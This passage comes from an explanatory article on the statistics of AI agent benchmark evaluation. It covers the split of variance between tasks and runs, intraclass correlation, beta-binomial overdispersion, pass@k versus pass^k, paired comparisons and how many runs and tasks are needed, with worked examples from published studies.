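Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the split as a single number next to the mean score. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = B / (B + W).

The ICC is also the correlation between two runs on the same task. If it is 1, the agent either always passes or always fails each task, so a second run repeats the first. If it is 0, knowing that the agent passed a task once doesn't help predict whether it will pass that task again any better than the overall mean does. The ICC is about 0.54 for the invented five-task agent and about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in the example above.

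The ICC shows how much repeated runs improve an estimate of the success rate across similar tasks. Running each task m times is as informative as running m / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC) times as many tasks once each. With m = 10 and an ICC of 0.5, this factor is about 1.82, so ten runs on each of 500 tasks (5,000 runs in all) estimate that success rate about as precisely as one run on each of 910 tasks.

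Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC on two question-answering benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA questions have three levels of difficulty and may require web searches, files and calculations. FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions, and eight model set-ups 64 times on 50 FRAMES questions. A language model checked the answers, and runs longer than 120 seconds counted as failures.

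| Questions | GPT-4o: passed | GPT-4o: ICC | GPT-5: passed | GPT-5: ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| GAIA Level 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |
| FRAMES (50) | 63.5% | 0.74 | 77.3% | 0.50 |

The other six set-ups on FRAMES fell between these two, from 0.62 to 0.71. Both models are old by late 2026, but the results still show how widely the split can vary. They also show that repeating a short benchmark does little to reduce uncertainty about performance on similar questions. GPT-5's score on GAIA Level 3 comes from 1,664 runs on 26 questions, yet its 95% interval for similar questions is 28% to 60%. For those 26 questions alone, the interval would be about ±1.5 points.

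The estimated ICC fell as the number of runs grew. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it was 0.43 with two runs per question, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues concluded that evaluators need 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

Much of that decline comes from their formula. They estimate B from the variance of the observed pass rates, but chance makes those rates vary even when the questions are equally hard. With m runs, this adds W/m to the estimate, an error that is large for two runs and tiny for 64. Correcting their published figures for GPT-4o on Level 1 gives an ICC of 0.57 with two runs and 0.56 with 64. On Level 3, the corrected values are 0.20 with two runs, 0.27 with four and 0.30 with 64. A few runs per question may therefore be enough to estimate the ICC if the evaluator uses the corrected formula and has enough questions.

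### What a low intraclass correlation means

The ICC falls when runs are erratic, but also when tasks are similar in difficulty, and the number alone does not distinguish the two. Mustahsan and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 "poor reliability" and describe a higher one as a sign of more predictable behaviour. Yet an agent that has a 95% chance of passing each task has an ICC of zero, because its success rate does not differ between tasks and B is therefore zero. Most users would call that agent dependable. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest has an ICC of 1.

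On GAIA Level 3, GPT-5's results varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's, even though its ICC was higher (0.63 versus 0.30). Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the higher ICC as a gain in consistency, but their figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a low ICC because it failed nearly every task, which left little variation either between tasks or between runs.

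On FRAMES, where GPT-5 had a lower ICC than GPT-4o, its results were less stable, with a within-task variance (W) of about 0.09 against 0.06. But the between-task variance (B) changed more, falling from 0.17 for GPT-4o to 0.09 for GPT-5 as GPT-5 succeeded on more of the questions. Reporting W and B separately shows both changes, which the ICC alone can't distinguish. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing the within-task variance alongside the ICC.

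An ICC can also describe differences between agents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates it across set-ups attempting the same task, so a high value means that one run can tell the set-ups apart fairly reliably. The paper warns against pooling several tasks in this calculation, because differences in difficulty would then be counted as differences between set-ups. In Mustahsan and colleagues' use, a high value means that one run can tell easy questions from hard ones fairly reliably, which a benchmark can do well even if it separates agents badly.

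Which differences count as noise depends on the claim being made. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) extended the separation of variance to scaffolds, using 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. They measured reliability as the share of variance in scores that reflects the differences of interest. Rankings of complete agents, each a model with its scaffold, had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. For rankings of the models alone, it was 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do better in one scaffold and some in another.

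In the formula of Hardy and colleagues, adding scaffolds reduces the variance due to pairings of model and scaffold, but adding tasks does not. Most of the benchmarks had two or three scaffolds, and even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Few combinations of task, model and scaffold were run more than once, so the analysis could not separate chance variation between runs from effects specific to one combination.

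### Ability, difficulty and overdispersion

The variance split describes one agent at a time. If many agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can estimate the strength of each agent and the difficulty of each task together. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for intelligence and school tests, does this with one number for each:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + θ − δ,

where p is the chance that the agent passes the task, θ is the agent's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and α sets the chance for an average agent on an average task. With α = 0, an agent of ability 1 has a 50% chance on a task of difficulty 1 and an 88% chance on a task of difficulty −1.

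The simplest way to model repeated runs is to treat them as independent coin flips with probability p, so that the number of passes follows a binomial distribution. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that real results are overdispersed, meaning that the number of passes varies more than this model predicts. They replaced the binomial with a beta-binomial distribution, which draws a random success rate from around p for each pairing of agent and task, then flips the coins at that rate. A single number, κ, controls how tightly the drawn rates cluster around p.

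If p is 50% and each pairing has four runs, 12.5% of pairings would pass all four or fail all four if the runs were independent coin flips. In the beta-binomial model with κ = 1, 55% would. The correlation between two runs of the same pairing is 1/(κ + 1), so runs agree strongly when κ is small and behave almost like independent coin flips when κ is very large.

Buran and Čadek fitted both versions to results from the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and from Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. The beta-binomial version fitted markedly better on both. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (the correlation was at least 0.995), but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. This is because results from runs of the same pairing are correlated, so ten of them carry less information about the agent's general ability than ten independent results would.

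The two researchers later joined a larger team that applied the model to security scanners. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, tested whether ten small models could rediscover 95 known software vulnerabilities, with four runs per vulnerability in each of two set-ups. The beta-binomial again predicted held-out results far better than the binomial. Letting some vulnerabilities separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others brought no further improvement. (The paper at one point describes a small κ as a sign that runs agree less, but its equations and its conclusion imply the opposite.)

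Overdispersion in this model can have causes other than erratic behavior by the agent. The Rasch model gives each agent one ability for all tasks, so it underestimates how often a generally weak agent will pass a task that uses a library it knows well. If that agent passes the task in every run, the beta-binomial fits the unexpected result with a lower κ. The runs might also agree because they shared a condition, such as the same slow server. Both explanations can produce the same number of passes, so κ cannot distinguish between them.

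Ignoring correlation among repeated results on the same task can make an estimate look far too precise. For repeated verdicts by model graders on one dataset, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that binomial intervals, which ignore this correlation, were about twelve times narrower than beta-binomial intervals, which allow for it.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends a broader family of such models for small evaluations. These models group runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas, and estimate the variation at all levels together. The estimate for a task with only three runs then also uses results from similar tasks, so three passes out of three do not lead to an estimate of 100%. The models rely on assumptions about how success rates are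 distributed, which evaluators need to check against the data.

### Why a total score can vary less or more than coin flips

Overdispersion is compatible with the 34.4% example, in which scores varied less than coin flips would predict, because the two results concern different quantities. Buran and Čadek compared each agent's passes on each task with a predicted rate for that pairing. The 2.1 points in the example are the predicted variation in the total score, assuming that all 500 tasks have the same pass rate.

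Unequal difficulty reduces the variation in the total score between runs because the within-task variance, p(1 − p), is largest when the task's success rate p is 50% and falls towards zero at either end. If two tasks each have a success rate of 50%, the within-task variance is 0.25 for each, and the score on the pair has a standard deviation of about 35 points between runs. If the rates are 90% and 10% instead, the mean is still 50%, but the within-task variance falls to 0.09 for each and the standard deviation to about 21 points.

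A disturbance that affects many tasks in the same run makes scores vary more between runs than W/N predicts. The formula relies on good and bad luck cancelling across tasks, but a slow model service or an overloaded machine pushes many results in the same direction. Suppose that DeepSWE-preview's success rate on every task were 2 points higher on quiet evenings and 2 points lower on busy ones, and that both were equally common. The standard deviation between runs would rise from 1.5 points to √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5. With 50,000 similar tasks instead of 500, the contribution from luck on individual tasks would shrink to 0.15 points, but the 2 points from the service would remain.

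Unequal task difficulty lowers the spread of total scores and a shared disturbance raises it, so a standard deviation below the coin-flip prediction doesn't rule out a disturbance. A better check is to estimate W from the results of individual tasks over repeated runs, then compare √(W / N) with the standard deviation of the total scores. For the five invented tasks, the corrected W of 0.127 predicts 15.9 points, and the ten scores had a standard deviation of 17.0. With only ten runs, a difference this small is no sign of a disturbance. A standard deviation twice the prediction would be good reason to search the run records for outages or other shared causes. The check cannot detect a problem that affected all ten runs equally.

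## Success on average, in any run and in every run

An agent's average success rate isn't always the figure a user needs. A programmer who can check each attempt and try again needs only one run to succeed, while a company whose agent repeats the same payment job every night needs every run to succeed.

Pass@1 is the probability that a single run passes, averaged over tasks. The mean score over repeated benchmark runs estimates it. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k is the probability that all k runs pass, again averaged over tasks. If task i has success rate pᵢ and the runs are independent, then

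pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

pass^k = average of pᵢ^k.

Pass@k comes from research on models that write short programs. The benchmark paper *PythonSaga* (2024) credits it to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced a better way to estimate it, which later studies of agents adopted. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k to measure how dependably customer-service agents follow company rules. GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

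Suppose one agent always passes half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance of passing each task on every run. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first agent gets the same results in every run, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are also 50%. For the second, pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%, and pass^5 is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. An evaluator therefore can't work out pass@5 or pass^5 from the average score alone.

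### Estimating the measures from repeated runs

If an agent passes a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The evaluator then averages over tasks.

For example, suppose an agent passes a task in 3 of 10 runs and k is 2. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten runs. In 21 of them both runs failed, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 ≈ 0.533. In 3 of them both runs passed, so pass^2 is 3/45 ≈ 0.067.

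A simpler method is to put the observed pass rate of 0.3 into the formulas for independent runs, which gives 0.51 for pass@2 and 0.09 for pass^2. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k, and for the same reason it overestimates pass^k. The counting method is right on average whenever m is at least k. If m equals k, it gives the share of tasks that passed at least once and the share that passed every time. Running each task more than k times gives a steadier estimate, because the method then averages over every possible set of k runs.

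### Pass@2, pass^2 and the within-task variance

For a task with success rate p, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one pass by

[1 − (1 − p)²] − p = p(1 − p).

Requiring both attempts to pass lowers the chance of success by

p − p² = p(1 − p).

Averaged over tasks, pass@2 is higher than pass@1 by W, the average within-task variance, and pass^2 is lower than pass@1 by the same amount. In the example of three passes in ten runs, both gaps are 0.233, which equals the corrected estimate of the within-task variance, 10/9 × 0.3 × 0.7.

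*The test your agent never took*, by the evaluation company LayerLens, gives an example. Qwen3.7 Max attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified twice in the same scaffold and scored 70.6% and 72.8%. It passed 66.4% of the tasks both times and 77.0% at least once, each 5.3 points from the average score of 71.7%. The scores differ by only 2.2 points, but 53 tasks changed result: 32 went from fail to pass and 21 from pass to fail. Half the share of tasks that changed result is an estimate of W, here 0.053, or about a quarter of the total variance. Two runs are therefore enough for a first estimate of how much of the variance comes from tasks and how much from runs. Some of the 53 changes may have come from timeouts or unstable tests, which the records do not distinguish from changes in the agent's work.

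The gain from retries and the loss from requiring every run to pass are always equal for k = 2, but they can differ with more runs.

### Programming agents and a documentation assistant

In the ten-run study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 87.9% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The measured values are much closer together because the tasks differ in difficulty.

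Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a narrower range, with a pass^5 of 49.1%, a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass@5 of 76.2%. The study's largest gain from retries came from the same model in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where five attempts raised its success rate from 35.4% to about 60%. That is still slightly below its single-attempt rate in nano-agent.

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied a system in use at Adobe that answers questions about product documentation. The system decides for itself what to search for and how many searches to make. The researchers asked it 739 questions ten times each and counted a run as successful if the pages it retrieved included a reference page known to answer the question. The system succeeded in 61.5% of runs. It succeeded at least once on 69.4% of questions and every time on 50.9%. The difference between those last two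 figures is the 18.5% of questions on which the result changed between runs.

Finding the right page is an imperfect measure of success, because a system can answer correctly from another page or find the right page and still answer wrongly. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared the answers. A language model judged that 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs of answers to the same question, about a quarter, differed in substance. In 44% of those pairs, the runs first diverged in their searches, most often because one run began with more searches than the other. In 185 pairs, the answers contradicted each other on a fact even though both runs had followed the same steps until they wrote the answer.

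### Twenty runs of 507 office tasks

Agents in ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, handle requests such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims from simulated customers and employees. The grader compares the records the agent leaves in a database with the required result, and for some tasks it also checks the final reply.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks. The table shows five of the models.

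| Model | Pass@1 | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra's result changed between runs on 129 tasks and Kimi K3's on 408. Astra passed 231 tasks in every run and failed 147 in every run, while Kimi K3 passed 68 and failed 31. If someone could recognise a correct result and discard the others, Kimi K3 would complete far more of these tasks within 20 attempts. If every attempt had to succeed, Astra would be suitable for more than three times as many tasks as Kimi K3.

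Comparing pass^20 across publications also requires knowing which formula each one uses. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports a pass^20 of 25.25% for GPT-5.4, which passed 128 of the 507 tasks in all 20 runs. Li and colleagues count the same 128 tasks but report 30.62% for the same model, because they raise each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 passes in 20 runs then adds 0.95²⁰, or 0.36 of a success, but adds nothing under the counting method. They chose this biased formula because it can still distinguish between models on difficult tasks, where the unbiased estimate is often zero.

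Pass^20 is also very sensitive to rare faults. Li and colleagues count errors in the model service and the testing system as failed runs. If such errors affected 1% of runs at random, an agent that otherwise always passed a task would have only an 82% chance of passing it 20 times in a row (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Some of the difference between two models' pass^20 scores may therefore come from the services that run them.

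A model can be consistent on one benchmark and erratic on another. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing, GPT-6 Astra averaged 44% per run but passed only 13% of the tasks in all eight runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 had similar averages, 28% and 29%, but Gemini passed 18% of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passed almost none in all eight. On *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, Astra's success on the yes-or-no tasks hardly depended on the number of attempts. By the fifth attempt, two weaker models came close to Astra's pass@k (success in at least one of k attempts), but their pass^k (success in all k) fell. Guessing alone would produce a high pass@5 on yes-or-no tasks.

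### Princeton's reliability evaluation

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tried to measure consistency directly, as one of several properties that make an agent dependable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's validation questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks in which an earlier audit had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

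They measure outcome consistency by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of the five runs that passed. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and close to 0 if the results divide almost evenly. The expression equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), so the average is 1 minus four times the average within-task variance, with no correction for the small number of runs. As a result, an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would score about 0.2 with five runs, although its true consistency on this scale is 0.

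Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and even the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order of those actions. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall score from consistency, how well an agent copes with rephrased instructions and technical faults, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. This score rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Unlike pass^k, the score measures more than success, so an agent that always succeeds loses points if it takes different steps or spends different amounts of money each time.

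Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the project's summary of these results, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs differ more. A simpler explanation is that weak models fail consistently. An agent that passes 10% of its runs must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.64, while one that passes half of them can score as low as 0. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent failure explains why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. Outcome consistency is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

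### Which measure suits which use

Pass@k suits work in which the user can run the agent several times and reliably identify a correct result. One example is speeding up a program, if the user can measure its speed and has thorough tests of its behaviour. The user may need up to k runs per task but can stop at the first success.

Without such a check, the user can't obtain the success rate that pass@k describes, because picking one of five results at random has the same chance of success as running the agent once. DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 of 52.9% depends on the developers' tests, which a programmer with a new bug report would not have. The agent's own signs of success aren't a safe substitute. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs of 12 models on ThinkingBox and found that 81% had ended normally after the agent had changed at least one record. An imperfect check also gives wrong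 work more chances to pass as k grows. In office tasks like these, a failed attempt may already have changed a booking or issued a refund. Every run in the benchmark starts from a fresh copy of the records, but a real second attempt would start from the records as the first attempt left them.

Pass^k suits unattended work that repeats the same task, such as a nightly job, or that should treat identical cases identically. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and refuses it in the other two. Customers in the same position would get different answers, and the airline might face legal claims.

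Pass^k is less informative about unattended work in which each task is different. If an agent handles 1,000 unrelated requests once each, the expected number of failures depends only on pass@1. The two agents that average 50% would each fail about 500 of them. The chance of completing all five tasks in a random draw is 3.1% for both agents, even though their pass^5 scores are 50% and 3.1%. The most important question in such work is whether pass@1 is high enough to do without a human reviewer. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work and still be unacceptable on its own.

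Pass@1 is the natural default for ranking agents because it gives every run equal weight and doesn't require choosing k, a choice that can change the order. In the ThinkingBox table, Kimi K3 ranks first by tasks passed at least once, but fourth both by average and by tasks passed every time. Claude Opus 5 ranks fourth by tasks passed at least once and first by the other two measures. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@1, pass@k and pass^k together. Readers also need k and the number of runs to interpret pass@k and pass^k.

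### Is consistency separate from accuracy?

The main argument for treating consistency as a separate property is that two agents with the same accuracy can need different handling. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its developers can study those failures, and its users can send such tasks to a person. They can do neither if the agent fails different tasks each time. The results of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 on ThinkingBox show that such differences occur between current models and can be large.

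This advantage depends on recognising the tasks that will fail. Repeated runs identify them on a benchmark, but most real requests are new. An agent's own confidence could help if it were lower on the tasks it goes on to fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that models had generally become better at using confidence to tell their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

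One objection is that consistency will improve on its own as agents get better, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones. The objection has some force when k is small. If the average success rate is 95%, pass^2 must lie between about 90% and 95%, so it tells us little more than the average does. But pass^20 can be anywhere from 36%, if every task has the same 95% chance of success, to 95%, if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. High accuracy therefore makes consistency redundant only for tasks that the agent will repeat just a few times.

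Consistency can also be undesirable. As Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, someone who wants new ideas from an agent doesn't want the same list each time. Variation also helps when an agent gets several attempts and a reliable check can identify a correct one. Of the two agents that average 50%, the erratic one solves 96.9% of tasks within five attempts, while the consistent one still solves half.

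An agent can be consistent by repeating the same mistake. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning from patient records, reports the share of cases in which all runs reach the same verdict. It then divides that share into cases where the verdict is right (pass^k) and cases where it is wrong. A hospital that saw only that the runs agreed could mistake consistently wrong verdicts for reliability.

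## Deciding whether one agent is better than another

One agent can score higher than another because it is more capable, because its runs were luckier, or because the benchmark contains tasks that suit it. Comparing the agents task by task lets an evaluator estimate how much of the gap could be due to luck and the choice of tasks.

### A comparison on five tasks

The evaluator first has to decide whether the comparison should show that a new agent is better on 500 particular tasks or better at that kind of work, which takes more evidence. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, also recommends fixing in advance the smallest improvement that would justify choosing the new agent, and accepting "unresolved" as a possible outcome. Both agents should attempt the same tasks with the same grader and resource limits, since different memory settings alone can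 produce a gap of several points in their scores.

Suppose the developers change the instructions of the hypothetical agent that averaged 50% on five tasks, then run the new version ten times on each task.

| Task | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| C | 50% | 90% | +40 |
| D | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| E | 0% | 20% | +20 |
| Mean | 50% | 62% | +12 |

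The evaluator averages the ten runs within each task, subtracts the old average from the new one, and takes the mean of the five differences. The differences have a standard deviation of 19.2 points, so the standard error of the 12-point gain is 19.2 / √5, or 8.6 points. This standard error reflects both luck in the runs and the choice of tasks. With only five tasks, a 95% interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors on each side of the estimate, instead of the 1.96 used with many tasks, because five differences give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. The interval runs from −12 to +36 points.

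For a claim about these five tasks only, luck in the runs is the only source of uncertainty. If W₁ and W₂ are the average within-task variances of the two versions, N is the number of tasks and m is the number of runs per task, the standard error is

√((W₁ + W₂) / Nm).

The corrected variances are 0.127 and 0.096, which give a standard error of 6.7 points and an interval from about −1 to +25. Both intervals include zero and a gain of 20 points, so the 100 runs establish neither that there was an improvement nor that the versions are equally good.

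Treating the two columns as results on unrelated sets of tasks would have tripled the standard error for similar tasks, to 26.7 points. Task A is easy for both versions and task D is hard for both, and subtracting within each task removes that shared difficulty.

### Shared difficulty and related tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the general formula for this paired comparison. Let D be the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two agents' true success rates. The standard error for a claim about similar tasks is then

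√((D + W₁/m + W₂/m) / N).

The between-task variance of the difference in the two agents' success rates, D, equals B₁ + B₂ − 2C, where B₁ and B₂ are the agents' between-task variances and C is the covariance of their success rates. C is large when the same tasks are hard for both agents, which is usually the case. An unpaired comparison leaves out C, so pairing usually narrows the confidence interval without extra runs. Miller recommends publishing the difference, its paired standard error, the confidence interval, and the correlation between the two agents' scores.

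Tasks that share a source aren't independent, so Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between results within each group of related tasks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for one model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two standard errors differed by only 10%. To compare two agents, the evaluator applies the same correction to the differences between their scores on each task. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, so a standard error clustered by project would be a rough estimate.

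### How much averaging helps

The benefit of repeated runs depends on how W₁ and W₂ compare with D. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimated both sources of noise for pairs of models across many benchmarks. In paired comparisons, the noise from runs was usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks, so averaging over runs could make a comparison much more sensitive.

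Repeated runs remove a smaller share of the variance from a single model's score than from a comparison between two models. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark. Even unlimited repetition would therefore remove only 5% to 41% of the variance in a model's score as an estimate of its performance on similar tasks. Comparing two models on the same tasks cancels much of the between-task variance, so run-to-run variation makes up more of what remains.

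Wang illustrates the combined effect with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, for two models that each solve about half.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
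| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

In a second example, Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two ways of training the same model. With pairing and one attempt per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Those versions came from different stages of training, so this is not quite the same as running one fixed agent five times.

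Readers who have only two published scores, each from a single run, can estimate the standard error of the difference as √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the score and N is the number of tasks. Wang found that this rule of thumb holds on most of the benchmarks. At a score of 75% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.9 points, so a gap of less than about 3.8 points is not significant.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging repeated runs. In an example from Miller, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The total variance is 1/4, and two thirds of it lies within questions, where averaging can reduce it. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so its answer to each question is always right or always wrong. The total variance is still 1/4, but all of it now lies between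 questions, where more runs can't reduce it.

Averaging over many runs can also make a trivial difference significant. Wang gives the example of one model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another with a 61% chance. With enough runs, the difference between them will be statistically significant, which is a good reason to decide beforehand how large a difference matters.

### How many benchmark runs to make

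Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs needed from two probabilities that the evaluator chooses. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

If one benchmark run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two agents' averages over n benchmark runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At a significance level of 5%, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around the true one, so for 80% of them to pass that line, the true difference Δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

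n = 2(z for significance + z for power)² × σ² / Δ²,

where the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, detecting a 2-point gain requires 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 4 ≈ 8.8, or 9 benchmark runs per agent. Detecting a 1-point gain requires 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. On SWE-bench Verified, that is 36,000 task attempts across the two agents. With one run per agent, the true difference must be about 5.9 points for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

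Detecting a 1-point gain takes 8 runs at the lowest standard deviation Bjarnason and colleagues observed (0.7 points) and 51 at the highest (1.8 points), so evaluators need a good estimate of σ before they start. Wang recommends calculating it from the variation within each task, not from the spread of a few total scores. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual tasks. But the task-level method assumes that no disturbance, such as a slow server, affects many tasks at once.

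### More runs or more tasks

The figures of 9 and 36 runs account only for chance variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. To show that an agent is also better on other, similar tasks, the evaluator must allow for D, which more runs of the same tasks don't reduce.

Suppose each agent has a within-task variance of 0.113, the earlier estimate for DeepSWE-preview, and the difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across tasks, so D is 0.04. To detect a 2-point gain on similar tasks with 80% power, the evaluator would need the following.

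| Runs per task | Tasks | Total runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5,200 | about 5,200 |
| 3 | about 2,300 | about 6,800 |
| 9 | about 1,300 | about 11,500 |
| Unlimited | about 780 | unlimited |

No number of runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would be enough. Where suitable tasks already exist, the cheapest design in this example is to run many of them once. Miller's own example has the same limit. On 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Miller's value for D is slightly too large. The stated correlation of 0.5 gives 12.9 and 6.8 points, and even unlimited answers would only reduce the figure to 5.7.)

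New tasks are rarely free, because someone has to write and check them. For a fixed budget, the most precise design uses about

√((W₁ + W₂) / D × cost of a new task / cost of one run by both agents)

runs per task. If a new task costs 20 times as much as one run by both agents, the example above gives about 11 runs per task. If the two costs are equal, it gives two or three. The evaluator should spend more on tasks when the agents have different strengths, which makes D large, and more on runs when they are similar but erratic.

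Huang studied how many tasks a comparison needs by replaying published results as if the evaluator had stopped early. A share of the tasks was enough if the partial results reached the full benchmark's conclusion with at most 5% errors in either direction and left at most 25% of comparisons unresolved. AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks, τ-bench needed 25%, and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from SWE-bench, needed more than 95%. The partial results were compared with only one completed set of results, which could change if the agents ran again.

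### Ties at the top of SWE-bench Verified

A task that both agents always pass or always fail doesn't help to rank them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 published entries on SWE-bench Verified. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 tasks separated any of the ten.

McNemar's test is a suitable paired test for comparing two single runs, and it uses only the tasks on which the agents disagree. If one agent alone passes b tasks and the other alone passes c, the difference is significant at the 5% level when |b − c| exceeds roughly 1.96√(b + c). Neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically disagreed on 61 tasks, so a significant difference would have required a lead of about 16 tasks, or 3 points. The typical lead was one task, and the test found no significant difference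 in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and entries scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, it found a significant difference in 14 of 23 pairs.

Liu and colleagues caution that their tests leave out variation between runs, because each entry has only one run. A single run isn't enough to measure that variation separately, but it already contributes to the disagreements that the tests count. If luck affects each task independently, the tests account for it.

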